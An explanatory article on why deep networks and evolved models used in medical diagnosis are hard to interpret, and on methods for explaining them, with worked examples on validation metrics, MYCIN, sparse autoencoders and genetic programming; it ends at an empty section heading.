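# Opaque Deep Networks and Evolved Models in Medical Diagnosis, and How to Make Them Explainable

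## What a diagnostic model does and what it means to explain one

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes in information about a patient and returns a diagnosis or, more often, the probability that the patient has a particular disease. The information may be a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, blood test results or a physician's answers to on-screen questions. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) counts the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by early December 2025. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total at more than 1,600 by September 2026. Some of these devices are used for purposes other than diagnosis, but radiology has more of them than any other specialty.

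Many diagnostic models are opaque, or "black boxes". People can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the reasons for an output, even with full access to the program. This problem is separate from secrecy. If a company published every number inside an opaque model, physicians would still not know why it flagged a given patient.

### How developers build and score a model

Developers usually start from labelled cases, which are records of past patients whose diagnosis is known, for instance from a biopsy. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A good match on those patients proves little, because the model may have fitted their peculiarities, so developers also need to validate it by measuring its performance on patients who were not used in training. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support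 medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, on patients from the same population, from external validation, on patients from another place, period or setting. External validation is a harder test and more informative for a hospital considering buying the model.

The worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it using data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. Researchers then tested it in an external validation on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had cancer.

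Someone has to choose a threshold for acting on a model's probability. For ADNEX, experts often recommend 10%, so a patient whose estimated risk of malignancy is 10% or higher has more extensive surgery. Choosing this threshold is a value judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for every one needed to treat a malignant tumour.

Once a threshold is set, each patient falls into one of four groups. The counts below are for an invented set of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

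| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Model clears the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. The probability that a flagged patient has the disease is the positive predictive value, here 90 out of 270, or 33%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. If half of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 82%. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is misleading here because a rule that declared everyone healthy would score 90%, higher than the model's 81%.

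Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the external validation. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers (95% sensitivity) and did not flag 296 of the 460 benign tumours (64% specificity).

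The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put even a woman at extreme risk below the threshold. ADNEX did less well on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match actual outcomes. There were 23% more cancers than its estimates implied.

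These measures also don't show that patients do better when physicians use the model. Lunde's survey of 1,357 devices found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

### Networks and evolved models

Most of the argument about opacity concerns neural networks. A neural network is a model made of many simple arithmetic units joined in layers, and training sets the strength of each connection. A "deep" network has many layers. Deep networks are attractive in medicine because they can work on raw data, such as the pixels of a scan, without anyone deciding beforehand which features matter. For example, developers have trained deep networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from tracings recorded while the heart was beating normally. Because a cardiologist can't find the irregular beat in such a tracing, it is important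 to learn what the network is responding to.

A genetic algorithm is a search method that can find almost any kind of model. It begins with a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats this over many generations. Developers may use it to choose which blood tests a model should take as inputs, or to adjust a network's settings. In the branch called genetic programming, the candidates are themselves formulas, rules or programs, so a person can at least print out the result, though not always understand it.

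### MYCIN, and the difference between explaining and justifying

The demand for explanations goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to advise on infections of the blood, and later on meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by its builders, describes the program's two main parts, a store of if-then rules and an "inference engine" that chained them together. The engine worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the bacterium. It looked for rules that could settle the goal and prompted the physician for the facts those rules needed. In one rule, a Gram-negative stain and a round shape counted as strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale that ran up to 1) that the organism was *Neisseria*.

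*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a physician could question MYCIN. In the sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN then prints, in English, the rule it is working on. The organism is already known to be a Gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, and if the infection began outside the hospital, that points strongly to a particular family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step up the chain of reasoning and explains why the family matters. Typing HOW traces the chain in the other direction, to show where an established fact came from. For the Gram stain, MYCIN answers that the physician entered it earlier.

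MYCIN also performed well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers, then had eight outside specialists rate the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. The specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford infectious disease faculty. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small test.

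Yet MYCIN could not explain the medical reasons behind its rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain this information and could only cite the rule. Its choice of which question to ask first sometimes had no medical reason and depended on the order in which somebody had entered the rules.

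*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) distinguishes explanation from justification. An explanation, in the narrow sense, describes what a program did to reach its conclusion, while a justification shows why that was reasonable. Swartout compared the usual expert system to a cook who follows a recipe and gets a decent cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. He wanted justifications drawn from medical knowledge, but a record of being right on new patients is also a reason to believe an output, even when there is no explanation. People disagree about whether such a record is enough.

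### What physicians asked for, and what learned models took away

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reported what 146 physicians wanted from computer consultants. Each physician rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked highest (1.42), ahead of being portable and available at any time (1.14). Imitating a physician's thought processes scored lower (0.64), and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked near the bottom (−0.45).

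The survey is decent evidence that these physicians expected to be able to question a machine as they would a colleague. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have done with the answers, and it does not show that they cared more about explanation than about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe came close to that last conclusion when they wrote that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however impressive its accuracy. But the physicians did not have to choose between the two. They were asked whether a system must *never* be wrong, and a physician can say no to that while caring very much how often it is wrong. The sample also leaned toward physicians interested in medical computing. Eighty-five of the 146 had signed up for a Stanford course on the subject, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians nearby.

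Medical AI then moved away from programs that could meet this demand. Hand-written rules are slow to collect, and no specialist could write down rules for turning the pixels of a scan into a diagnosis. Models that learn from data avoid both problems. By 2020, *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, by Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, treated reliance on powerful but opaque models as the central fact about medical AI at the time.

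Moving to trained networks meant losing the written rules. Each step in MYCIN's reasoning corresponded to a rule that one specialist had agreed to and another could dispute, and if a rule was wrong, somebody could find it and change it. A trained network contains no such rules, only numbers set by the training procedure, and there is no author who can explain what any one of them means. MYCIN's explanations of its reasoning were also accurate almost by construction, because they were English translations of the rules the program was applying. For a network, somebody has to construct the explanation separately and then show that it is accurate.

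MYCIN had never contained the deeper medical reasons for its rules, so they were not lost in the change. People could at least have asked the specialists for those reasons, although Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

### Kinds of explanation

There are two broad ways to make diagnostic models more explainable. One is to build an interpretable model, simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) lists decision trees, sets of rules and linear formulas as the usual candidates. The other is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces after training. This may be a surrogate, a readable model fitted to imitate the opaque one,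 or a feature attribution, a set of numbers for how much each input contributed. For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap that colours the regions that most affected the output.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that tumour size counts for more than age across all patients. A local explanation describes what led to one output, such as what raised this woman's estimate to 30%. An input that hardly matters on average may still decide a particular case. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) compare a general understanding of AI with physicians' understanding of laboratory tests. Physicians know in general which chemical reactions produce a result, and they use the tests even though they cannot explain the result of any individual test. Amann and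 colleagues think general understanding may be enough for some uses of AI, while others, depending on the risk, will need an explanation of each prediction.

The most troublesome distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Suppose a model detects pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the film. The mark is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A heatmap that highlighted the corner would be faithful but look absurd, while one that highlighted only a cloudy patch of lung would look right but hide the model's use of the mark. The faithful heatmap also explains the diagnosis without justifying it, because understanding how the model reached the diagnosis gives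 a physician reason to distrust it.

User surveys are a poor guide to whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its prediction. Combi and colleagues describe a system that predicted breast cancer recurrence with too many decision trees to read, and explained each prediction by reasoning from cases. Its developers gave a questionnaire to 32 oncologists, who rated the system well. Their approval is evidence that the explanations were plausible and perhaps useful, but it cannot show whether the cases had anything to do with how the trees reached the prediction.

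### Who wants an explanation

MYCIN's builders eventually settled on five reasons for wanting an explanation, which *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These don't all require the same kind of explanation. Debugging needs one that is faithful to how the model works, whereas one that is only plausible can still persuade, and may do so better.

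A developer wants to find a model's faults before it is used on patients. If an explanation shows that the model depends on the make of the scanner, the developer can change the training data and retrain the model. An explanation for this purpose can be as technical as needed.

A physician must decide whether to act on a particular output for her patient. She would use a local explanation to check whether the model has found something she missed or relied on a finding she knows to be an error. She is also morally and legally responsible for the decision, and MYCIN's builders gave this as the reason physicians must understand a recommendation before following it. She may not want an explanation every time, as Combi and colleagues expect experienced users to ask mainly about rare or surprising cases.

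Patients need to understand enough about a diagnostic model to consent to its use or refuse it. Amann and colleagues compare this to consenting to an MRI scan, where nobody expects patients to understand the physics, but they should be told the basic principle and the risks. For an AI system, they think the physician should explain at least its inputs and outputs and how it learned from examples.

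A regulator makes decisions about the whole product, so a global account is more useful to it, along with records of the training data and testing. These can help it judge whether good results at the trial hospitals are likely to hold up elsewhere and, after an injury, trace what went wrong.

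## Why a deep network cannot be read by inspecting it

A deep network is opaque even though each calculation inside it is simple, mostly multiplication and addition. A physician with enough time could check all the arithmetic and still not know what about the patient led to the diagnosis.

### From a scan to a probability

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a scan, these are the brightness values of the pixels, and for a patient record they are entries such as age or blood pressure. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then applies a non-linear step, which in many networks replaces a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the one before, until the last layer produces a single total, z. The network converts z into a probability with the formula 1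 / (1 + e^−z), so a total of 0 becomes 50% and a total of 2 becomes 88%.

The weights start out as random numbers, and training improves them by gradient descent. The training program runs some labelled cases through the network and calculates a penalty, which is large when the network gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, how quickly the penalty would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the penalty:

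new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network has only one weight, currently 0, and its input is 1 for a patient who has the disease. The total is 0, so the network gives a probability of 50%. The slope of the usual penalty is −0.5, so a step size of 0.1 changes the weight to 0.05 and raises the probability for the same patient to 51.2%. A real training run repeats this for all the weights at once, over many small batches of patients. Because training adjusts the weights only to match the labels more closely, they need not mean anything to a physician.

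### A network with two findings

Even a tiny network can be hard to read from its weights. Let x1 and x2 stand for two findings, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network has two units in the middle and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
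| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one finding is present and 0 otherwise. A rule like this could make medical sense. For example, swelling in one leg suggests a blood clot, while swelling in both legs more often has another cause, such as heart failure.

No single weight contains the rule. All four weights on the findings are 1, which wrongly suggests that each finding always counts in favour of the diagnosis. The −2 has an effect only when both findings are present, although it looks like general evidence against the diagnosis. To find the rule, a reader has to trace every combination of findings through the whole network.

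The input x1 also has no fixed effect on the output. It raises the output by 1 when x2 is absent and lowers it by 1 when x2 is present. Its average effect over the four combinations is therefore zero, even though changing it always changes the output. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another.

The interaction requires the non-linear step. Without it, the three formulas reduce to 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 when neither finding is present. No other weighted sum would work either, because one that gives 0 for neither finding and 1 for each finding alone must give 2 when both are present.

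A network can also implement the same rule with different weights. If we double the weights going into h1 and halve the weight coming out, every output stays the same. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the output either, and a layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders. The size and position of a weight therefore mean little on their own.

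### What makes large networks opaque

The two-finding network has seven numbers, few enough to work through by hand. Diagnostic models often have millions, according to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025). MedGemma 4B, a medical model that takes both images and text, has about four billion. It is one of the models examined in *PSF-Med* (2026). Reading out its four billion numbers at one per second would take roughly 127 years.

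Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats the number of parameters (the weights and constants) as the common cause of opacity. He adds two others, non-linearity and the lack of medical knowledge built into the model. Non-linearity alone can't be enough, because the two-finding network is non-linear and anyone can work it out in a few minutes. Size alone can be, because nobody could take in a weighted sum with a million terms. The two together make a network even harder to understand, because non-linearity lets findings interact and a larger network has more possible interactions. Two findings form only one pair, whereas 100 form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

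A deep network is hard to read unit by unit because a unit usually doesn't stand for just one thing, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper, describes how a concept such as "three-armed spiral galaxy" is spread over several units, while each unit contributes to several concepts. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a unit in an image-handling model that responded strongly to several distinct visual features but only weakly to unrelated ones such as triangles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit in a language model that might respond to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code.

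One explanation for this is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting their representations overlap. Suppose two units must represent three rare findings on a chest X-ray. The network could represent a pacemaker by the pair of values (1, 0), a rib fracture by (−0.5, 0.87) and a chest drain by (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can test for a pacemaker by multiplying each unit's current value by the matching value in the pacemaker's pair and adding the results. If the patient has only a pacemaker, the test gives 1. If she also has a rib fracture, the two pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the test gives only 0.5. If she has all three findings, the values cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them.

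Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together and the network can tolerate some interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that common or safety-critical features may need cleaner representations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) reports that the interference can also distort how similar two images appear inside a network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that units with several unrelated meanings arise even in networks with spare capacity, so adding units may not give each concept its own.

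With images, even the inputs lack clinical names. An ADNEX user knows what a patient's age means, but the brightness of the pixel in row 80, column 112 has no fixed clinical meaning, because that pixel may show rib in one patient and lung in the next. The patterns a network builds from pixels also may not match the ones radiologists name. Grote cites evidence that image networks tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

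### Training opacity, inference opacity and secrecy

Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity, and Hatherley and colleagues apply the distinction to medicine. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it can't say why it gives a particular output for a particular input, and training opacity when they can't say how the training data produced its parameters. If a network flags a scan for pneumonia, inference opacity keeps experts from saying what in the scan raised the probability, and training opacity keeps them from saying which past patients' data led the network to respond to that pattern.

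A model can have either kind of opacity without the other. The two-finding network has no inference opacity, but if somebody had trained it on thousands of patients, it could be impossible to say how the −2 came about. The final weights may depend on the random starting values and even on the order in which the program processed the patients. Conversely, a model might consist of a million simple counts from hospital records. Anyone could recalculate any one count, but nobody could keep track of how they all combined into a diagnosis.

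Commercial secrecy is a different problem. Publishing a model would remove neither kind of opacity, but it would make inference opacity easier to study, because the methods described next need access to the values inside the network. A hospital that receives only the final probability can't use these methods.

### Splitting a network's activity into nameable parts

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network meant to undo superposition. Researchers leave the original model unchanged and record the values that one of its layers produces for many inputs. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of values as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. It is called sparse because only a few entries may be active for any one input. In the X-ray example, a successful dictionary would have separate entries for the pacemaker, the fracture and the drain.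 Researchers name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

The rebuilt values can be very close to the originals. For MedGemma 4B, *PSF-Med* used a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, of which roughly 77 were active for each token (a small piece of the input). The dictionary left 0.54% of the variation in the layer's values unexplained.

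But close reconstruction is weak evidence that the entries mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation. On real networks, versions in which part of the dictionary or its activity was random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Because the scores were so close, a high score can't show that the named parts are real.

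Results on medical images are more encouraging, although they concern anatomy and not disease. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images to study two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, with a randomly weighted copy of BiomedParse as a control. An autoencoder could sometimes reconstruct the untrained network well, but the resulting entries identified anatomy poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.65. Ten entries from the trained BiomedParse preserved 87.8% of its original AUC of 0.907. That percentage slightly overstates the result, because random guessing would preserve 55%.

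Wesp and colleagues also had a language model describe 100 entries from each image model. A separate run of the same language model then tried to pick the right description for each entry from five options. It picked correctly for 83 of the DINOv3 entries and 70 of the BiomedParse entries, where guessing would get about 20. No clinicians rated the descriptions. The dataset also excluded pathological cases, so it is unknown whether the method would find entries for tumours or fractures.

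### Dictionaries for intensive care records

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which involved clinicians, studied networks that read 48 hours of intensive-care records, including heart rate, laboratory results and drugs given. The networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. They did not make diagnoses, but a diagnostic model might use the same kinds of measurements.

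Yeo and colleagues trained autoencoders on five types of network, using 28,626 patient episodes from one database and 46,140 from another. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 1,280 entries. An ordinary autoencoder might produce an entry that responds to one isolated reading, so the team tied each entry to a few variables and up to four time periods. A separate component then selected the entries that mattered most for each patient's prediction, and a language model named the entries from examples.

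One entry combined rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, and the language model labelled it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". Patients for whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying. Other entries were less tidy, such as one for severe acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood) that also included a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues think the insulin may appear there because some of the patients had diabetes, rather than because the drug is directly connected to the acidosis.

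There is some evidence that the networks depend on these entries. When the researchers removed the 26 that ranked highest for a patient, the predicted probability of death changed by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points when they removed 26 of the selected entries at random. The entries were also fairly stable. After the researchers retrained the whole system, 77% of matched entries still shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% by chance.

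Comparisons with other explanation methods gave less clear results. Yeo and colleagues altered the measurements that each method ranked as important and checked how much the prediction changed. Their method did best on four of the five networks when they replaced each measurement with the patient's own nearest reading of the same variable, but on only one when they used the typical value across patients.

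Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 of the names on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. Six names received a 2 from at least one clinician, in some cases because the name was too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for measurements that could not show the type of shock. Because the clinicians judged the names from the same information that the language model had used to write them, their ratings are evidence that the names are plausible but not that they accurately describe the network.

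The same clinicians compared two written explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model had written one from the named dictionary entries and the other from a conventional list of important measurements. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the dictionary version's use of clinical concepts for 39 patients and the conventional version's for 4, with 7 ties. They judged each version more faithful to its source analysis for 4 patients, with 42 ties. The clinicians often disagreed about individual patients, and they agreed barely more than chance on which version used clinical concepts better.

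Most of the dictionary version's advantage seems to have come from the names. When Yeo and colleagues removed them and had another language model judge the explanations, the dictionary version won 24 comparisons and lost 23. When they instead had a language model summarise the conventional list for each patient first, the conventional version won 39 to 11. They acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source, so a good explanation may not reflect how the network reached its prediction.

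Yeo and colleagues also note that their method did poorly on one of the five networks, whose design blends information about different measurements too thoroughly for the dictionary to separate them. They have not tested the method on records longer than 48 hours. Both databases come from the same institution, so it is not yet known how well the dictionary's entries would apply at another hospital.

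## When models built by genetic algorithms can and cannot be read

A genetic algorithm may find anything from a network with thousands of weights to a single if-then rule, although people often group genetic algorithms with neural networks as "black boxes".

### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to choose which of eight blood tests a diagnostic model should use. She writes each possible selection as a string of eight digits, with 1 for a test the model uses and 0 for one it leaves out, so 10110000 means tests 1, 3 and 4. The genetic algorithm starts with a population of perhaps 100 random strings.

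Next, the program gives each string a fitness score. In this case it might train a small model on the chosen tests and use the model's AUC on other patients as the score. In selection, strings with higher scores have a better chance of becoming parents. In crossover, the program cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the ends. Cutting 10110000 and 01001101 after the fourth digit gives 10111101 and 01000000. Mutation occasionally flips a digit at random, which might turn 01000000 into 01000100. The new strings form the next generation, often along with an unchanged copy of the best string so far. The program repeats these steps until the scores stop improving or it reaches a set number of generations.

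A computer could try all 255 possible combinations of eight tests, but 161 findings have about 3 × 10^48 combinations, so some kind of search is necessary.

Genetic programming represents each formula or rule as a tree. Findings and constants usually sit at the ends of the branches, and operations such as AND or + sit where branches meet (Espejo, Ventura and Herrera, 2010, *A Survey on the Application of Genetic Programming to Classification*). Crossover swaps whole branches between two parents. For example, crossing "fever AND age over 60" with "cough OR lactate above 2" might produce "fever AND lactate above 2" and "cough OR age over 60".

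### Three uses in medicine

Developers use genetic algorithms to choose a model's inputs, as in the blood test example. This doesn't make an opaque model readable. A network that uses five blood tests has fewer possible interactions between inputs than one that uses 50, but its weights still have no clinical meaning.

Researchers also use genetic algorithms to set a neural network's weights or design. In *EVOTER*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) evolved the weights of small networks that recommended treatment for heart failure, and they describe the networks as opaque. Setting the weights by evolution instead of gradient descent did not make them any easier to read.

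Only genetic programming evolves the diagnostic rule or formula itself. The formula can also be a surrogate for an existing network. The printed result may be a page of nested arithmetic.

### Why an evolved formula can be unreadable

The search optimises whatever the fitness score measures. If the score measures only accuracy, a formula with 300 nodes (operations, findings and constants) scores higher than a five-node formula that misdiagnoses one more patient.

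Evolved formulas also tend to fill up with code that has no effect on the output, a problem known as bloat. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several explanations. One is that useless code protects a formula from damage. If crossover replaces part of a branch that the formula then multiplies by zero, the output stays the same and the offspring keeps its parent's score. Another is that many more long formulas than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that has stopped finding improvements drifts towards long ones. A third, which could be true alongside the other two, is that useless code spreads because it sits next to useful code.

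A developer could log every crossover and mutation in the run, but the log would not give medical reasons for the values in the model. It might show, for example, that in generation 31 a threshold changed at random from 2.1 to 2.4 and the score rose.

### Removing the useless code

Some bloated formulas are easy to clean up. This one has 13 nodes:

(x1 − x1) × x4 + max(x2, x2) + x3/x3

- x1 − x1 is always 0, and 0 × x4 is also 0.
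- The larger of x2 and x2 is x2.
- x3/x3 is 1, provided x3 is not 0.

This leaves x2 + 1, which has three nodes. Only x2 affects how the formula ranks patients, although the original seemed to combine four findings.

The condition on x3 matters in practice. In *Algebraic Simplification of GP Programs During Evolution*, Wong and Zhang (2006) used a common form of division that gives 0 whenever the divisor is 0, but their rules replace anything divided by itself with 1. For a patient whose x3 is 0, the original formula therefore gives x2, while the simplified one gives x2 + 1. If x3 were the number of previous heart attacks, which is 0 for most people, the simplified formula would give most patients a different score.

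Wong and Zhang's worked example is a program with 16 nodes and two inputs that reduces to the number 0.3, so it gives the same output whatever the inputs are.

Banzhaf and Bakurov simplified formulas by comparing the outputs of their branches. If two branches gave the same outputs on all the training data, the program replaced the larger with the smaller. They tested this on five datasets, including one on how well the body absorbs drugs taken by mouth, with no limit on formula size. Removing only code that had no effect made the formulas two to three times smaller on average. Merging branches with merely similar outputs made them 10 to 20 times smaller, but the best formulas became much less accurate. In one example, the formulas simplified this way were reduced to a single node and were of little use.

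Developers can simplify evolved programs after the run or during it. Wong and Zhang did it during the run. In a test on photographs of coins, simplifying every second generation cut the average program from 44 nodes to 35, and accuracy was 97.4% with simplification and 97.3% without. In *Genetic programming for medical classification*, Zhang and Wong (2008) then applied the method to two medical problems. The programs were much smaller than those from ordinary genetic programming and slightly more accurate. Zhang and Wong consider them easier to interpret than the patterns other methods find, but a program with no useless code can still be hard to understand.

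### A formula that stays obscure

Consider an invented formula in which a higher score means a higher risk:

lactate × (creatinine − potassium) + potassium² / haemoglobin

It has 11 nodes, counting potassium² as potassium × potassium, so it is shorter than the bloated formula above, but none of its terms cancel out.

A patient with a lactate of 2, creatinine of 1, potassium of 4 and haemoglobin of 12 has a score of about −4.7. If her lactate rises to 3, which is usually a bad sign, the score falls to −7.7. For a patient with kidney failure whose creatinine is 6 and potassium 5, the same rise in lactate increases the score by 1. As in the two-finding network, a change in one input can raise or lower the output depending on another input.

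The subtraction also makes no physical sense, because it takes potassium in millimoles per litre from creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. At the many hospitals that report creatinine in micromoles per litre, the first patient's creatinine would be 88 rather than 1, and her score would rise to about 169.

A physician can calculate this formula by hand for any patient. She can also see that the subtraction is strange and refuse to use the formula. But the algebra does not give her a medical reason for the subtraction, and if the formula had 100 nodes, she could not follow the calculation either. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes evolved formulas as only "potentially interpretable", for instance when they contain few operations, features and constants.

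Developers can forbid formulas that mix incompatible units, though the permitted formulas may be longer. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair* (2025) tested a method for repairing such formulas on rules for scheduling appointments. The repaired rules were slightly longer than those from ordinary genetic programming.

### Trading accuracy for length

The simplest way to get shorter rules is to include length in the fitness score. Bojarczuk, Lopes and colleagues (2004), in *A constrained-syntax genetic programming system for discovering classification rules*, used this score:

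fitness = sensitivity × specificity × simplicity

Simplicity is 1 for a single node and falls steadily to 0.5 at 45 nodes, the maximum size Bojarczuk and colleagues allowed. A rule with one condition, such as "age over 60", has three nodes and a simplicity of 0.98. A rule with three conditions has 11 nodes and a simplicity of 0.89. If sensitivity times specificity is 0.70 for the short rule, the longer one needs more than 0.77 to beat it. Simplicity never falls below 0.5 because they did not want to eliminate long candidates early in the run, when these might still contain useful parts.

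A penalty like this fixes the price of length before anybody knows what the extra length would buy. The alternative is to treat accuracy and length as two separate objectives and keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose a run finds these four formulas:

| Nodes | AUC | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.83 | No, the 11-node formula is shorter and better |
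| 40 | 0.85 | Yes |

The three remaining models form a Pareto front. Physicians can decide whether a gain of 0.01 in AUC is worth another 29 nodes. *PISA* (2025) offers users a similar choice for models that predict how long patients will survive.

Optimizing for both accuracy and length is not always the best way to find good trade-offs between them. Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA*, compared this approach with a search that optimized accuracy alone but recorded the best trade-offs it found. The accuracy-only search consistently found a better range of trade-offs on average, even after the researchers improved the two-objective version. Both searches used a template that limits the size of expressions, so the result does not mean that developers can ignore length altogether.

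### Evolved rules on five medical datasets

Bojarczuk and colleagues also required every candidate rule to be a list of alternatives, each made of conditions joined by AND, such as "age over 60 AND fever present". A condition could compare a finding only with a value of the right type, and no finding could appear twice in the same alternative. These restrictions ruled out nested arithmetic and contradictions such as "male AND female".

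They ran the system with 500 candidates for 50 generations and compared it with C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. For each dataset, they trained on four-fifths of the records and tested on the rest, repeating this five times so that every record was used for testing once.

| Dataset | Records | Findings | Classes | Evolved rules, accuracy | C4.5, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
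| Chest pain | 138 | 161 | 12 | 80.3% | 73.2% |
| Ljubljana breast cancer | 277 | 9 | 2 | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| Dermatology | 358 | 34 | 6 | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 2 | 93.5% | 94.8% |

The fifth dataset covered 124 children with tumours of the adrenal gland, and the task was to predict how long they would survive after surgery. For deaths between one and two years after surgery, C4.5 had an accuracy of 88.2%, against 78.8% for the evolved rules. But C4.5's "tree" had no branches and predicted that no child would die in that period, so its sensitivity was zero. The evolved rules were much more useful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 78%, though this result rests on only eight deaths. For the six deaths between two and five years after surgery, the evolved rules also failed, with a sensitivity of 10%.

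The rules for the tumour data were very short, averaging 1.7 to 2 conditions depending on the period. Bojarczuk and colleagues report that the user found them comprehensible overall, but did not test this formally. They give no rule lengths for the other four datasets, so readers cannot tell from the table how readable the rules behind those accuracies were.

### EVOTER's rules

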